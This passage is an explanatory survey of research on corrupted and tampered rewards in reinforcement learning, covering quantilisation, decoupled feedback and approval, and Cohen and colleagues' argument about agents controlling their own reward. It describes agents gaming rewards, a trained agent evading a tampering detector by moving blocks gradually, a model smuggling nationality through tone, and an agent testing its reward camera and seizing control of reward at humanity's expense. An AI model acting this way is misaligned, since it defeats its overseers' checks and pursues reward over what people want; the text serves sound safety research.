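Suppose the robot has explored ten risky rooms and observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, with 0.1 in the cellar and 1 in the shower. It treats corruption as unlikely, so it settles in the shower. The class also contains a world where the true reward is 0.1 in the shower and 1 in the cellar, and the channel swaps the two. This world meets the assumptions, since only those two rooms are corrupt and high true rewards are as common as before. The robot observes the same rewards there, so it goes to the shower and gets a true reward of 0.1 per step when it could have had 1 in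 the cellar.

Being suspicious of the shower doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the robot considers only these two worlds and gives the swap a probability w. It expects a true reward of 1 − 0.9w in the shower and 0.1 + 0.9w in the cellar, and it is certain of 0.9 in the room with the second-highest observed reward, say the study. It therefore prefers the shower if w is below one ninth, the study if w is between one ninth and eight ninths, and the cellar above that. But the class also contains a world in which the cellar has swapped with the study instead of with the shower, where settling in the study loses 0.9 per step. Settling in the cellar loses just as much if no room is corrupt. Whichever room the robot prefers after seeing all the rewards, that room is the worst choice in some world.

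The robot fails because it cannot find out in which rooms its reward is corrupt. It learns about the shower's reward only by standing in the shower, where the sensor is broken. If it could also learn about that reward from the kitchen, it might discover the fault.

### How much this result proves

The theorem proves that a bad class of worlds exists, but not that every class meeting the assumptions is bad or that household robots are likely to be in one. The regret is also the maximum over the class, taken after the agent has fixed its prior and therefore its behaviour. If the prior gives the swap between shower and cellar a probability of 1%, the robot's expected regret from staying in the shower, counting only those two worlds, is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. The agent by definition maximises expected true reward, so by its own beliefs no other policy would do better on average.

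A good prior can therefore make the agent perform well, but the theorem shows that the observed rewards may never correct a bad one. The proof requires only that, in at least one of the worlds, the agent strictly prefers one room after seeing the rewards in every room. Everitt and colleagues note that almost all priors meet this condition, although some very uniform ones do not.

They also point out that their results don't apply when the agent knows exactly how observed reward relates to true reward, since it could then work out a correct reward function. Partial knowledge may help too. Suppose an engineer tells the robot that one room in a hundred deserves a reward of 1 and that the sensor short-circuits in one room in fifty, independently of the room's true reward. The probability of observing a 1 is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 0.03. When the robot observes a 1, the probability that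 the true reward is also 1 is 0.01 ÷ 0.0298, or about 0.34. The engineer's information, rather than the reward alone, would give the robot good reason to distrust the highest rewards it finds.

### Corrupt rewards that stick out

Some assumptions do let an agent identify the corrupt states. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that true reward changes gradually from one state to the next and that corrupt rewards break this pattern. The designer supplies a distance between each pair of states, and their true rewards may differ by no more than that distance.

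The algorithm measures how badly each state violates this rule when compared with all the others. It marks states as corrupt, starting with the worst violation, until the remaining states no longer conflict. It then replaces each corrupt state's reward with the lowest value the rule allows, given the rewards in the remaining states.

Mancuso and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 cells with the goal in one corner. The true reward falls from 10 at the goal to 6 at the far edges, and neighbouring cells differ by at most 1. Two of the other corners have a true reward of 6 but an observed reward of 11, beside cells with 6 or 7. A standard agent went straight to one of these corners and collected a true reward of 48 per episode, out of a possible 64. An agent that used the algorithm reached 64 but needed 57,000 episodes, while a standard agent that saw the true rewards needed 31,410. The algorithm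 also reached 64 in a grid where the best route passed through corrupt cells, a case that the paper's guarantee of an optimal policy doesn't cover.

The assumption rules out world B and similar twins, because a reversed reward is as smooth as the original and so doesn't look unusual. It also rules out faults that spread gradually, such as damp that raises the observed reward a little in the hallway, more in the bathroom and most in the shower. An agent that relied on the algorithm would not detect such a fault. The assumption also requires a suitable measure of distance between states, so the designer must already know something about how the true reward varies.

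### Choosing at random among good rooms

A robot that can't find the corrupt rooms can avoid depending on any single one by quantilising, which means choosing at random among good options instead of taking the best one. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the method for agents whose goals leave out things that people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market but not to avoid causing a crash.

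In Everitt and colleagues' version, the agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. For the ten rooms above, with at most two corrupt, their formula gives a δ of about 0.55, so the robot picks one of the five rooms with an observed reward of 0.6 or more. The table shows the average true reward for three ways of choosing a room.

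| How the robot chooses | No corruption | Shower and cellar swapped |
|---|---|---|
| The highest observed reward | 1 | 0.1 |
| Any room at random | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| A random room with observed reward of at least 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.62 |

Quantilising costs the robot 0.2 per step if the channel is sound, but saves it from the worst outcome if the shower is corrupt.

The general guarantee comes from balancing two risks. If δ is low, the robot may pick a mediocre room. If δ is high, few rooms qualify and a corrupt one is a larger share of them. In an easy environment with N states, all of them risky, about (1 − δ)N states or more qualify. At most q of these are corrupt, and the rest have a true reward of at least δ, so the average true reward is at least

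δ × (1 − q ÷ ((1 − δ)N))

This is highest when δ = 1 − √(q/N), and the regret per step is then at most 1 − (1 − √(q/N))². If one of 1,000 rooms is corrupt, δ is about 0.97, at least about 32 rooms qualify, and the regret per step is at most about 0.06.

Choosing at random also lets the robot infer more from its reward. In this example, the robot has at most about a 3% chance of picking the corrupt room, wherever it is, so it can be about 97% confident in advance that the reward in its chosen room will be correct. A robot that always picks the highest reward can't be this confident, because the corrupt room may be the one with the highest reward. If the quantilising robot ends up in the shower and has a particular reason to suspect showers, it should lower its confidence.

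The assurance depends on how the robot randomises. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent with many actions, only one of which leads to a sound state, where the reward is just below 1. All the others lead to a corrupt state, where the observed reward is 1 but the true reward is 0. An agent that sometimes takes a random action will nearly always end up in the corrupt state. A quantilising agent with δ of at most 0.5 chooses at random between the two states, so it ends up in the sound one half the time.

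The same problem arises when an agent has to keep moving to earn reward and choose between whole policies. There may be hundreds of ways to circle the lagoon, so an agent that picks a high-scoring policy at random might just pick one of those. The paper's general version therefore bases the random choice on the states that supply the reward, but it requires the agent to evaluate every fixed policy, which is impractical. For the boat race, Everitt and colleagues speculate that a quantilising agent could give up about 20% of the score and then choose from many winning policies.

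### Experiments with quantilisation

Everitt and colleagues tested quantilisation on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles had 0.1. Each agent ran 100 times for a million steps, and the table shows the average true reward per step. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action. Here it took a random action 10% of the time, while the softmax version chose actions more often the higher their estimated value.

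| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning averaged an observed reward of about 0.92 in all three settings because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agents had observed rewards between 0.84 and 0.98, so anyone who saw only these numbers would have thought all the agents were doing about equally well.

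The quantilising agents' results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.18 to 0.45, because an agent that settles on the corrupt tile gets no true reward. With one goal tile and δ = 0.8, an agent equally likely to settle on the goal or the corrupt tile would have averaged 0.45. The actual average was 0.049, which suggests that the agent nearly always ended up on the corrupt tile. The theorem does not apply to this grid because it requires high rewards to be common, and most tiles here have a true reward of only 0.1. The results show that quantilisation can help even without the theorem's guarantee, but also that it can fail.

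Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, studied a version of the quantilising agent that imitates people. It ranks human demonstrations by a reward that may leave out part of what the designer wants, then imitates a random one from the top fraction q. Here q is a share of the demonstrations, not a number of corrupt states. No action becomes more than 1/q times as frequent as it was among the demonstrators. If the reward can only overstate how well an action serves the designer, and overstates the demonstrations by at most k on average, then it overstates the agent's behaviour by at most k/q on average, or 10k when the agent imitates the top 10%. If the reward can also understate performance by any amount, this guarantee no longer holds, and plain imitation has the best guarantee.

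Carey compared quantilisation with reinforcement learning and plain imitation on three simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing pinball without trapping the ball between two bumpers for endless points. Quantilisation beat reinforcement learning on all three. It clearly beat imitation only on the hopping task, using the top 1% of demonstrations, and did somewhat worse on the other two. Pinball was the only task where the theory provided a guarantee.

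In practice, a designer has to decide how large the top fraction should be and what to draw it from. *MONA* (2025), a paper on a different remedy for reward hacking, describes both choices as difficult. In the ten-room example, the right δ is hard to choose because it depends on how many rooms might be corrupt, and the robot can't learn that number from its rewards.

Researchers have since applied similar ideas to systems that generate several answers or actions and pick the one with the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that true reward can rise and then fall as this selection becomes stronger, and it proposes ways to stop near the peak. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a softer selection, which spreads the choice over several high scorers, on models that control robots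 from images and instructions. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Softer selection among 75 candidate actions raised this figure by about 8 to 9 percentage points at the better settings, but spreading the choice very widely lost most of the gain.

None of these methods makes the reward more accurate. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reducing optimisation pressure "does not fix an inherently unreliable reward signal". If most of the high-scoring rooms were corrupt, a robot that chose among them at random would still usually pick a corrupt one.

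## Checking a state's reward from somewhere else

Everitt and colleagues call a state self-observing if the agent learns the state's reward only while in it, as the house robot did with the shower. In ordinary reinforcement learning every state is self-observing, so the agent has nothing to check a false reward against.

Suppose the robot can stand in the kitchen, where its sensor works, and ask its owner whether it should be in the shower. The owner's answer is about the shower, but the robot receives it while its sensor is dry. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback, and *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes it as feedback on hypotheticals.

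In the formal model, an agent in state s receives a pair:

(s′, O_s(s′))

Here s′ is a state that the environment picks at random, and O_s(s′) is the reward of s′ as the agent observes it from s. O_s(s′) is blank if the agent can't observe the reward of s′ from s. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which O_s(s′) is blank unless s′ and s are the same state. A state s is corrupt if any reward that the agent observes from it differs from the true reward R(s′).

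Everitt and colleagues discuss three ways to supply such feedback. An agent can watch an expert who knows the true reward. If the owner stands in the hallway and walks to the kitchen instead of the cellar, a robot in the hallway learns something about how the two rooms compare. An agent can also learn from stories such as novels, fairy tales and news reports, which describe what people value in situations far from the agent's own. Or a person can occasionally evaluate a situation carefully and give the agent that evaluation later, for example when the robot is back in the laboratory.

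A robot may misread what its owner does, and a transmission fault may garble an evaluation. An agent that learns from stories might find a state in which it receives only stories about its own greatness. Decoupling helps because it lets an agent learn about a state's reward from other states. If the agent receives a false value in one of them, it may receive the correct value in another.

### Two rooms, at most one of them corrupt

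Suppose the house has only a hallway and a kitchen, every reward is 0 or 1, and the robot knows that at most one room is corrupt. An ordinary robot observes each room's reward only from inside that room, and it gets 0 for the hallway and 1 for the kitchen. A robot with decoupled feedback observes both rewards from each room, and it gets these same values every time. The table lists the four possible true reward functions and the rooms that would have to be corrupt for each robot to observe what it did.

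| True reward (hallway, kitchen) | Corrupt rooms, ordinary feedback | Corrupt rooms, decoupled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | none | none |
| 0, 0 | kitchen | both |
| 1, 1 | hallway | both |
| 1, 0 | both | both |

The ordinary robot can rule out only the last row, which leaves three possibilities, so it doesn't know whether the kitchen is better than the hallway. The robot with decoupled feedback can rule out every row except the top one, because any other true reward would make the observations from both rooms wrong.

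The second robot was lucky that its observations agreed. Suppose that from the hallway it had observed 0 for the hallway and 1 for the kitchen, but from the kitchen it had observed 1 for both. One of the rooms would have to be corrupt, and the robot couldn't tell which. It would still know that the kitchen deserves 1, since both observations agree, but the hallway could deserve either 0 or 1.

### Outvoting the corrupt rooms

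With enough observation points, an agent can find the true reward even when its observations disagree. Everitt and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 19. They assume that the agent can get from any state to any other and that at most q states are corrupt. The agent can then learn the whole true reward function in a finite expected time if each state's reward is observable either

- from at least one state that the agent knows to be safe, or
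- from more than 2q states.

The proof for a safe state is immediate, because observations from it are correct by assumption. For the other condition, suppose the agent can observe a reward from at least 2q + 1 states. At most q of the observations are wrong, so at least q + 1 are right. The correct observations all give the same number, so that number has a majority.

For example, if as many as three rooms may be corrupt, the robot needs to observe the study's reward from seven rooms. At least four observations are then correct, so the majority is right. With six rooms, the vote could split three to three. The seven observations must come from different rooms, since a corrupt room gives the same error every time.

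The robot also has to collect the observations. The proof uses an agent that wanders at random, and shows that in a house of ten rooms, with a direct route between any two, this takes at most 400,000 steps on average. That bound is very loose. A robot that moved to a random room at each step would cover all 100 combinations of observing room and observed room in about 520 steps on average.

Everitt and colleagues mention that slightly weaker conditions would also be enough, because an agent can work out which states are corrupt and then ignore them. Suppose at most one room is corrupt, and the robot observes a reward of 1 for the study from the hallway and the kitchen but 0 from the shower. The shower must be the corrupt room, so the robot can trust what it observes from the hallway about any other room, even one it can observe from nowhere else.

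Everitt and colleagues also prove that an agent can use this knowledge (Theorem 20). Under the conditions of Theorem 19, the regret per step of the agent that treats reward only as evidence falls towards zero, although the same agent could do very badly with ordinary feedback. The proof compares this agent with a simple policy that explores until it has learned the true reward and then applies a standard learning algorithm. The simple policy's average regret goes to zero in every world. The agent in the theorem is Bayesian and minimises expected regret under its prior. If it kept losing a fixed amount per step in any world to which it gives a positive probability, the simple policy would have lower expected regret, which is impossible.

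An ordinary agent can observe each state's reward from only one place. The conditions require more than 2q places, so the agent can meet them only if q is 0, which means its rewards are already trustworthy.

Watching an expert may not be enough either, because the agent learns mostly about states that the expert could reach from where they both are. In an example adapted from Everitt and colleagues, a robot waits in a bathroom for its owner to decide whether they stay there or go to the kitchen. The robot always perceives the owner as choosing the bathroom, yet half the time it ends up in the kitchen. Perhaps the owner wants the bathroom and manages to stay there only half the time, or perhaps the owner wants the kitchen, gets there only half the time, and the robot misperceives the choice. Both explanations predict exactly what the robot observes. Watching the owner in the kitchen doesn't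 help the robot tell which is true, because the owner's behaviour there has no effect on whether they move to the bathroom. A robot that considers misperception unlikely will therefore stay in the bathroom, even though the owner may want the kitchen.

Stories and careful evaluations are better for checking a state's reward from elsewhere. An agent can hear a story about almost any state from almost anywhere, and a person in the laboratory can evaluate any state that the agent describes. Everitt and colleagues conclude that both methods can overcome errors in the reward under reasonably realistic assumptions, as long as the errors come from the agent's senses.

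### Errors that several observations share

A fault in the robot's sensor could plausibly affect what the robot observes in the shower and nothing it observes in the kitchen. But if the owner is mistaken about the shower, the robot will get the same wrong answer in every room. By the definition above, every room from which the robot asks about the shower is then corrupt, so q is at least as large as the number of observation points and the vote guarantees nothing. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that irrational experts and mistaken evaluators call for different assumptions, and note that their no-free-lunch theorem still applies to decoupled feedback if nothing limits the corruption.

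An error shared by every room limits how strong the evidence from their agreement can be. If each of seven rooms independently has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, the majority is wrong only about 0.3% of the time. But if there is also a 5% chance of a shared fault that makes a bad state look good from every room, the robot will observe a unanimous "good" at least 5% of the time when the state is bad. The likelihood ratio of a unanimous "good" is therefore at most 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20, no matter how many rooms there are.

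The same problem arises when AI models judge the work of other AI models. *BAITBENCH* (2026) offers agents optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and two AI judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, decide whether an agent has cheated. Both judges belong to model families that the benchmark also tests, so each might be lenient towards models from its own family. To check this, the researchers had GLM-5.2, whose family was not among the agents, judge all 1,258 runs again. GLM-5.2 agreed with GPT-5.4 on 96.4% of runs and with Claude Opus 4.6 on 93.5%. This comparison can reveal an error specific to one family, but not a kind of cheating that all three models overlook, because they would agree on those runs too.

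An agent may also influence the observations meant to check it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) points out that the model being trained produces those answers. Suppose its better answers also tend to contain a certain keyword. People's choices show which answer they preferred but not why, so the reward model may learn to favour the keyword as well as the quality, and training then reinforces both. Asking more people to compare the same answers would not remove this error, because the keyword would still appear more often in the better answers.

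### A driver who checks her fuel gauge by reading it

The agent must know either q or which states are safe before it can use the theorem, and it cannot learn either from agreement between its observations. If seven rooms yield the same reward for the study, the observations could all be right or all be wrong. But if they split five to two, at least two rooms are corrupt, so an engineer who promised that at most one was corrupt was mistaken. The robot can therefore discover that its value of q is too low, but it cannot prove from any set of observations that the value is high enough.

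Philosophers call a similar problem bootstrapping. In an example by Jonathan Vogel from 2000, a driver called Roxanne has a reliable fuel gauge but no evidence that it is reliable. She sees that it reads "full", believes that the tank is full, and infers from these two beliefs that the gauge was right this time. After ten days of this, she has a flawless record for the gauge and concludes that it is reliable, although she has never looked in the tank.

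Vogel was arguing against reliabilism. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* discusses a version in which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it and the person has no reason to doubt it. Roxanne's beliefs about what the gauge reads meet this condition, and so do her beliefs about her tank, because the gauge works. Reliabilism therefore seems to let her justify believing that the gauge is reliable without testing it.

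Roxanne's record is no evidence that the gauge works. She takes her belief about the tank from the gauge, so the two will match every day whether or not the gauge works. The match has a probability of 1 either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A robot would make the same mistake if it collected ten rewards of 1 in the shower, concluded each time that the shower deserved 1, and counted this as ten successes for its sensor.

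In Stewart Cohen's problem of easy knowledge, someone sees a table that looks red and concludes that it is red. In one further step, the person infers that it is not a white table under red light, and so can apparently rule out trick lighting without checking the lamps.

Cohen considers a principle that would block both inferences. Under this principle, a source gives knowledge only to someone who already knows the source is reliable. Roxanne would then know nothing about her tank until she had tested the gauge. But she would have to test it with something else, such as a dipstick, and would first need to know the dipstick was reliable. In *The Problem of Easy Knowledge*, Cohen therefore looks for a response that doesn't rely on the principle.

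Many philosophers accept that people can have basic knowledge, which is knowledge from a source they have not yet shown to be reliable. They must then explain why Roxanne can't use it as she does. One answer is that an investigation supports a conclusion only if it could also have counted against it, and hers could not have. Cohen has also proposed that people can reason from a supposition. Someone who merely supposes that a table looks red, and infers under that supposition that it is red, might gain a reason to trust appearances before anything has appeared to them. Critics reply that the rule "if something looks red, believe that it is red" applies only when something does look red, so merely supposing that something looks red justifies nothing.

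*Easy knowledge* replies to Cohen by keeping basic knowledge and letting it serve as inductive evidence. It also questions whether the bootstrapping case is possible as he describes it. Others have tried to accept that bootstrapping yields knowledge, but Kallestrup (2012) argues in *Bootstrap and rollback* that these attempts fail because the reasoning is circular in a more general sense than philosophers had recognised.

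The robot's engineer doesn't need to settle this debate. Whatever entitles Roxanne to trust her gauge at the start, a dipstick could reveal an error in it that her daily readings could not. Decoupled feedback gives the robot a similar check on each room's reward. But the reason to think that the robot's observations fail separately has to come from outside that feedback, for example from an engineer who has inspected the wiring or tested the sensor in the laboratory with other equipment.

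### Feedback on actions the agent did not take

Decoupling can also change how an agent learns, even if the agent never works out which rewards are corrupt. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that can interfere with their own feedback. These agents learn from approval, a score that a supervisor gives an action after considering its long-term consequences. The agent therefore only has to choose the action with the highest approval at each step, without planning for later scores.

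An ordinary agent takes an action and receives a score for it. If the action tampers with the score, the agent never receives an accurate score for it. Under decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, then updates its policy using the score for the action it asked about.

Suppose the agent can either work, which has a true approval of 1, or tamper, which has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to whatever score arrives next. It currently does each half the time. The table shows the average score the agent observes for each action.

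| Training method | Score for working | Score for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approval | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled approval | 6 | 5 |
| Decoupled approval, if tampering raises only the score for tampering | 1 | 5 |

The ordinary agent learns to tamper. The decoupled agent at first tampers half the time, whichever action it asks about, so tampering raises both actions' scores by 5 on average, and working still leads by the true difference of 1. As the agent learns to tamper less, both scores fall by the same amount, so the lead doesn't change.

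This works because the added amount does not depend on the question. Uesato and colleagues call this assumption additive, query-independent corruption. They prove that, under it, the average update of one version of their algorithm equals the update an agent with uncorrupted scores would make. They consider the assumption too strong for many real settings. If an action raises only its own score, for example because the agent persuades the supervisor that persuasion is good, the decoupled agent also learns to tamper, as the last row of the table shows.

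Even where the proof applies, the agent learns only how the actions compare. For the version based on Q-learning, Uesato and colleagues show that the differences between the estimated values converge to the true differences in approval. The estimates may all be too high by some unknown amount. So the agent can learn which action the supervisor prefers, but it can't conclude from a high estimate that the supervisor is satisfied.

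Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encodes the feedback, and the agent can push or throw them. In one task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback was ever off by more than 10. In the table, policy gradient refers to algorithms that adjust the probabilities of actions directly.

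| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

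Most of the reduction in tampering came from using approval without long-term planning. The agents with ordinary approval tampered when they happened to pass a block, but they didn't take detours to reach one. Decoupling then cut tampering by a further half or more. With policy gradients, tampering fell to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from it and presumably bumped into the blocks by accident.

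The detector was a neural network that penalised suspected tampering and ended the episode. It caught every case when the researchers tried it on a separate standard agent. But an agent that trained against the detector learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without setting it off in 46% of episodes.

The supervisor in these experiments was a network trained on the true reward, so its approval was accurate from the start. A human supervisor would have to judge actions that the agent never carried out, which Uesato and colleagues expect to be harder than judging visible results. They averaged each result over only two training runs, although most results varied little between them.

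*MONA*, a more recent paper, tests a related method that also trains an agent to care only about the next reward and relies on an overseer's approval for foresight. In one of its tasks, a language model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decides on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the right decision, which gives the model a reason to hint at it in the rewritten text. With approval from an overseer, the model didn't do this. The researchers then tried a variant that they describe as conceptually related to decoupled approval. A frozen model made the decision from each rewritten application, and its result served as the approval score. The frozen model was separate from the agent, but it still based its decisions on what the agent wrote. The agent learned to convey nationality through the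 tone of its summary, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on it.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) studied what happens when the approval has to be learned. In this small grid world, an agent should push one box into a hole, but it can score twice by blocking a camera. In the data released with the original work, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning used this trick in 91.5% of cases. Agents trained with perfect approval never used it and did the task as intended in 99.9% of cases. Heath replaced the perfect approval with classifiers trained to predict good and bad behaviour. The best of the resulting agents also never used the trick, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath attributes the result to too little optimisation. The agent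 may not have trained long enough to learn to block the camera.

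## A number on a screen and the camera that reads it

The house robot had to work out which of its rewards were wrong, but even an agent whose rewards have all been correct may not know what they are tracking. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. They conclude that it can never tell the reward itself (the message) from whatever the task-giver meant the reward to report (the referent).

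The thought experiment begins with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1. The number always correctly shows how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. Someone points a camera at the box, a program converts the image into a number, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent starts without a model of the world, so it has to learn how its actions affect the reward and then choose actions that raise it. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains that assuming such a box sets aside the problem that any real report on the state of the world might be flawed.

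### Two hypotheses that fit the same data

Suppose the box has displayed 0.52, 0.55 and 0.6 on three days, and the agent has received rewards of 0.52, 0.55 and 0.6. It can explain them in at least two ways:

- the reward equals the number on the box
- the reward equals the number that the camera sees

Cohen calls the first model distal, because the box is further from the agent, and the second proximal. In other proximal models, the reward equals the number that travels down the wire from the camera, or the number in a particular cell of the computer's memory.

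As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both hypotheses predict every reward perfectly. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore 1, and more ordinary data would not change the agent's odds. The same was true of worlds A and B in the house robot's case, and no series of visits could distinguish them. Here, however, the agent can do something that makes the hypotheses predict different rewards.

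### Putting a piece of paper in front of the camera

The agent writes 0.9 on a sheet of paper and holds it in front of the camera while the box displays 0.6. The table shows what the agent could learn from the next reward.

| Reward | What the agent can conclude |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | The reward follows what the camera sees |
| 0.6 | The reward follows the box by a route that the paper doesn't block, such as a cable |
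| Any other number | Something else affects the reward, such as a person who has noticed the paper |

The agent has to know what number the box displays while the sheet of paper hides it. It could use a second camera, or, if the number changes slowly, it could infer that the number didn't jump from 0.6 to 0.9 in a few seconds.

In this set-up, the reward will be 0.9 because information from the box reaches the agent only through the camera. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a short account of the argument for general readers, explains that the agent can no longer believe its rewards always match the box, because it remembers one that matched the camera instead. The agent then concentrates on raising the number the camera reads.

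The agent could locate the cause more precisely with more tests. For example, it could leave the camera pointing at 0.6 and send a signal for 0.4 down the wire. If it then receives a reward of 0.4, the reward depends on the signal in the wire, and the camera matters only because it usually produces that signal.

The same problem can arise without a magic box. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives the example of an agent that receives a reward when its camera detects a human smile. The agent could test whether the smile has to be real by gluing a photograph of a smiling person to the lens.

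The number on the box is exactly what the task-giver wants to raise, but the agent can still end up pursuing something else because the number reaches the agent through a physical device. People often attribute cases like the boat that circled the lagoon to mistakes in specifying the reward. Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" because it suggests that a more careful designer could have avoided the problem.

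### What the test leaves open

The paper test can settle which physical event the reward follows. It doesn't settle which event the task-giver cares about.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines two probabilities. B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will observe a reward of r in state s, and C(r | s) is the probability that r is the true value of s. Suppose a chess program doesn't know which positions count as wins, so it gives each of three possible rewards a C of 1/3 in every state. It may still be certain that it will observe a reward of 1 if it rigs its sensor to report 1. In that state, B(1 | s) is 1 but C(1 | s) is 1/3. The paper assumes that B and C agree whenever the agent hasn't interfered with its sensor, and it uses the difference between them to design an agent with no incentive to interfere.

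The paper in front of the camera tells the agent about B. If it writes 1 on the next sheet, it can expect a reward of 1. To learn about C, it would have to distinguish between two claims about the task-giver:

- the task-giver wants the world to be good, and uses the camera to report on it
- the task-giver wants the camera to see high numbers

Given how the equipment works, both claims predict a reward of 0.9 when the paper shows 0.9, so the likelihood ratio between them stays at 1. An agent that treats reward as evidence can conclude that its reward channel is easy to fool, and that the 0.9 is corrupt if the task-giver wants a good world. But it can't learn from the 0.9 whether the task-giver wants one.

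Cohen and colleagues go further. They argue that an agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied people, and that "no observation can refute that". Whether they are right depends on what the hypothesis is about. If it is about what determines the reward, no observation will refute it because it is true. The agent receives a high reward whenever someone sends one, whatever the world is like.

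The agent's rewards can't refute a hypothesis about what people want, but the agent may have other evidence. Suppose an engineer walks in, sees the paper and takes it away. An engineer who wanted a good world would do this with probability, say, 0.9, because the paper hides the box. An engineer who wanted the camera to see high numbers would have little reason to do it, so the probability might be 0.05. The likelihood ratio is 18, which turns even odds into 18 to 1 that the engineer wants a good world.

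This is evidence against the hypothesis, but it does not strictly refute it. Perhaps the engineer wants the camera to see high numbers without any paper in the way. An exchange in the Hear This Idea interview shows how the hypothesis can survive any such correction. One of the hosts suggests holding paper in front of the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the designers would need some signal to tell it so, such as a button they press when a reward is wrong. The agent could then suppose that its reward is whatever the camera sees as long as nobody presses the button, which also fits all the data.

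But each correction makes the camera hypothesis more complicated, while the box hypothesis stays the same. An agent that gives simpler hypotheses a higher prior probability would therefore find the camera hypothesis less plausible after each correction. Cohen accepts that designers might be able to keep forcing corrections until the agent ignores the camera hypothesis, and he would like people to investigate whether this is feasible. No observation can rule out the camera hypothesis, but it doesn't follow that the agent must remain undecided.

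The engineer's behaviour matters only to an agent that cares what the engineer wants. On the constitutive reading, where the agent is after reward itself, it has already learned everything it needs from the paper test. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes this point about AIXI, a theoretical agent that always chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. If someone rewards AIXI by pressing a button, taking control of the button is a better way to get reward than working out what that person wants.

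### The assumptions behind the argument

Cohen lists six assumptions in the interview:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start out regarding the box hypothesis as far more plausible than the camera hypothesis.
4. It can test the two hypotheses at little cost.
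5. Some course of action open to it would give it enough power to control its own reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable opponent whenever winning is possible.

The last two concern what happens after the test. An agent trying to keep a 1 in front of the camera forever can always make success a little more likely. For example, it might raise the probability from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷ by building a defence against comets. Cohen and colleagues infer that it would compete with people for all the energy on Earth, and win. Someone could reject this conclusion and still accept that the agent would test where its reward comes from.

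Whether the agent runs the test depends mainly on its prior and on the cost. Suppose it collects an average reward of 0.7 per step by doing its work, and would collect 1 per step if it controlled what the camera saw. It gives the camera hypothesis a probability p, cares about the next T steps, and expects the test to cost c in lost reward. If the box hypothesis is true, it learns nothing useful and goes back to work. The test is worthwhile if

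p × 0.3 × T > c

With p = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the left side is 300, so the agent would give up almost 300 units of reward to run the test. Cohen gives the opposite case of an agent that considers one hypothesis a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards. The left side is then about 0.0000000015, so the agent would give up almost no reward to run the test.

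A low prior alone does not rule out the test. With the same billion-to-one odds, an agent that cared about the next trillion steps would again be willing to give up about 300 to run it. So the further ahead an agent plans, the more strongly it must favour the box hypothesis for the test not to be worth running.

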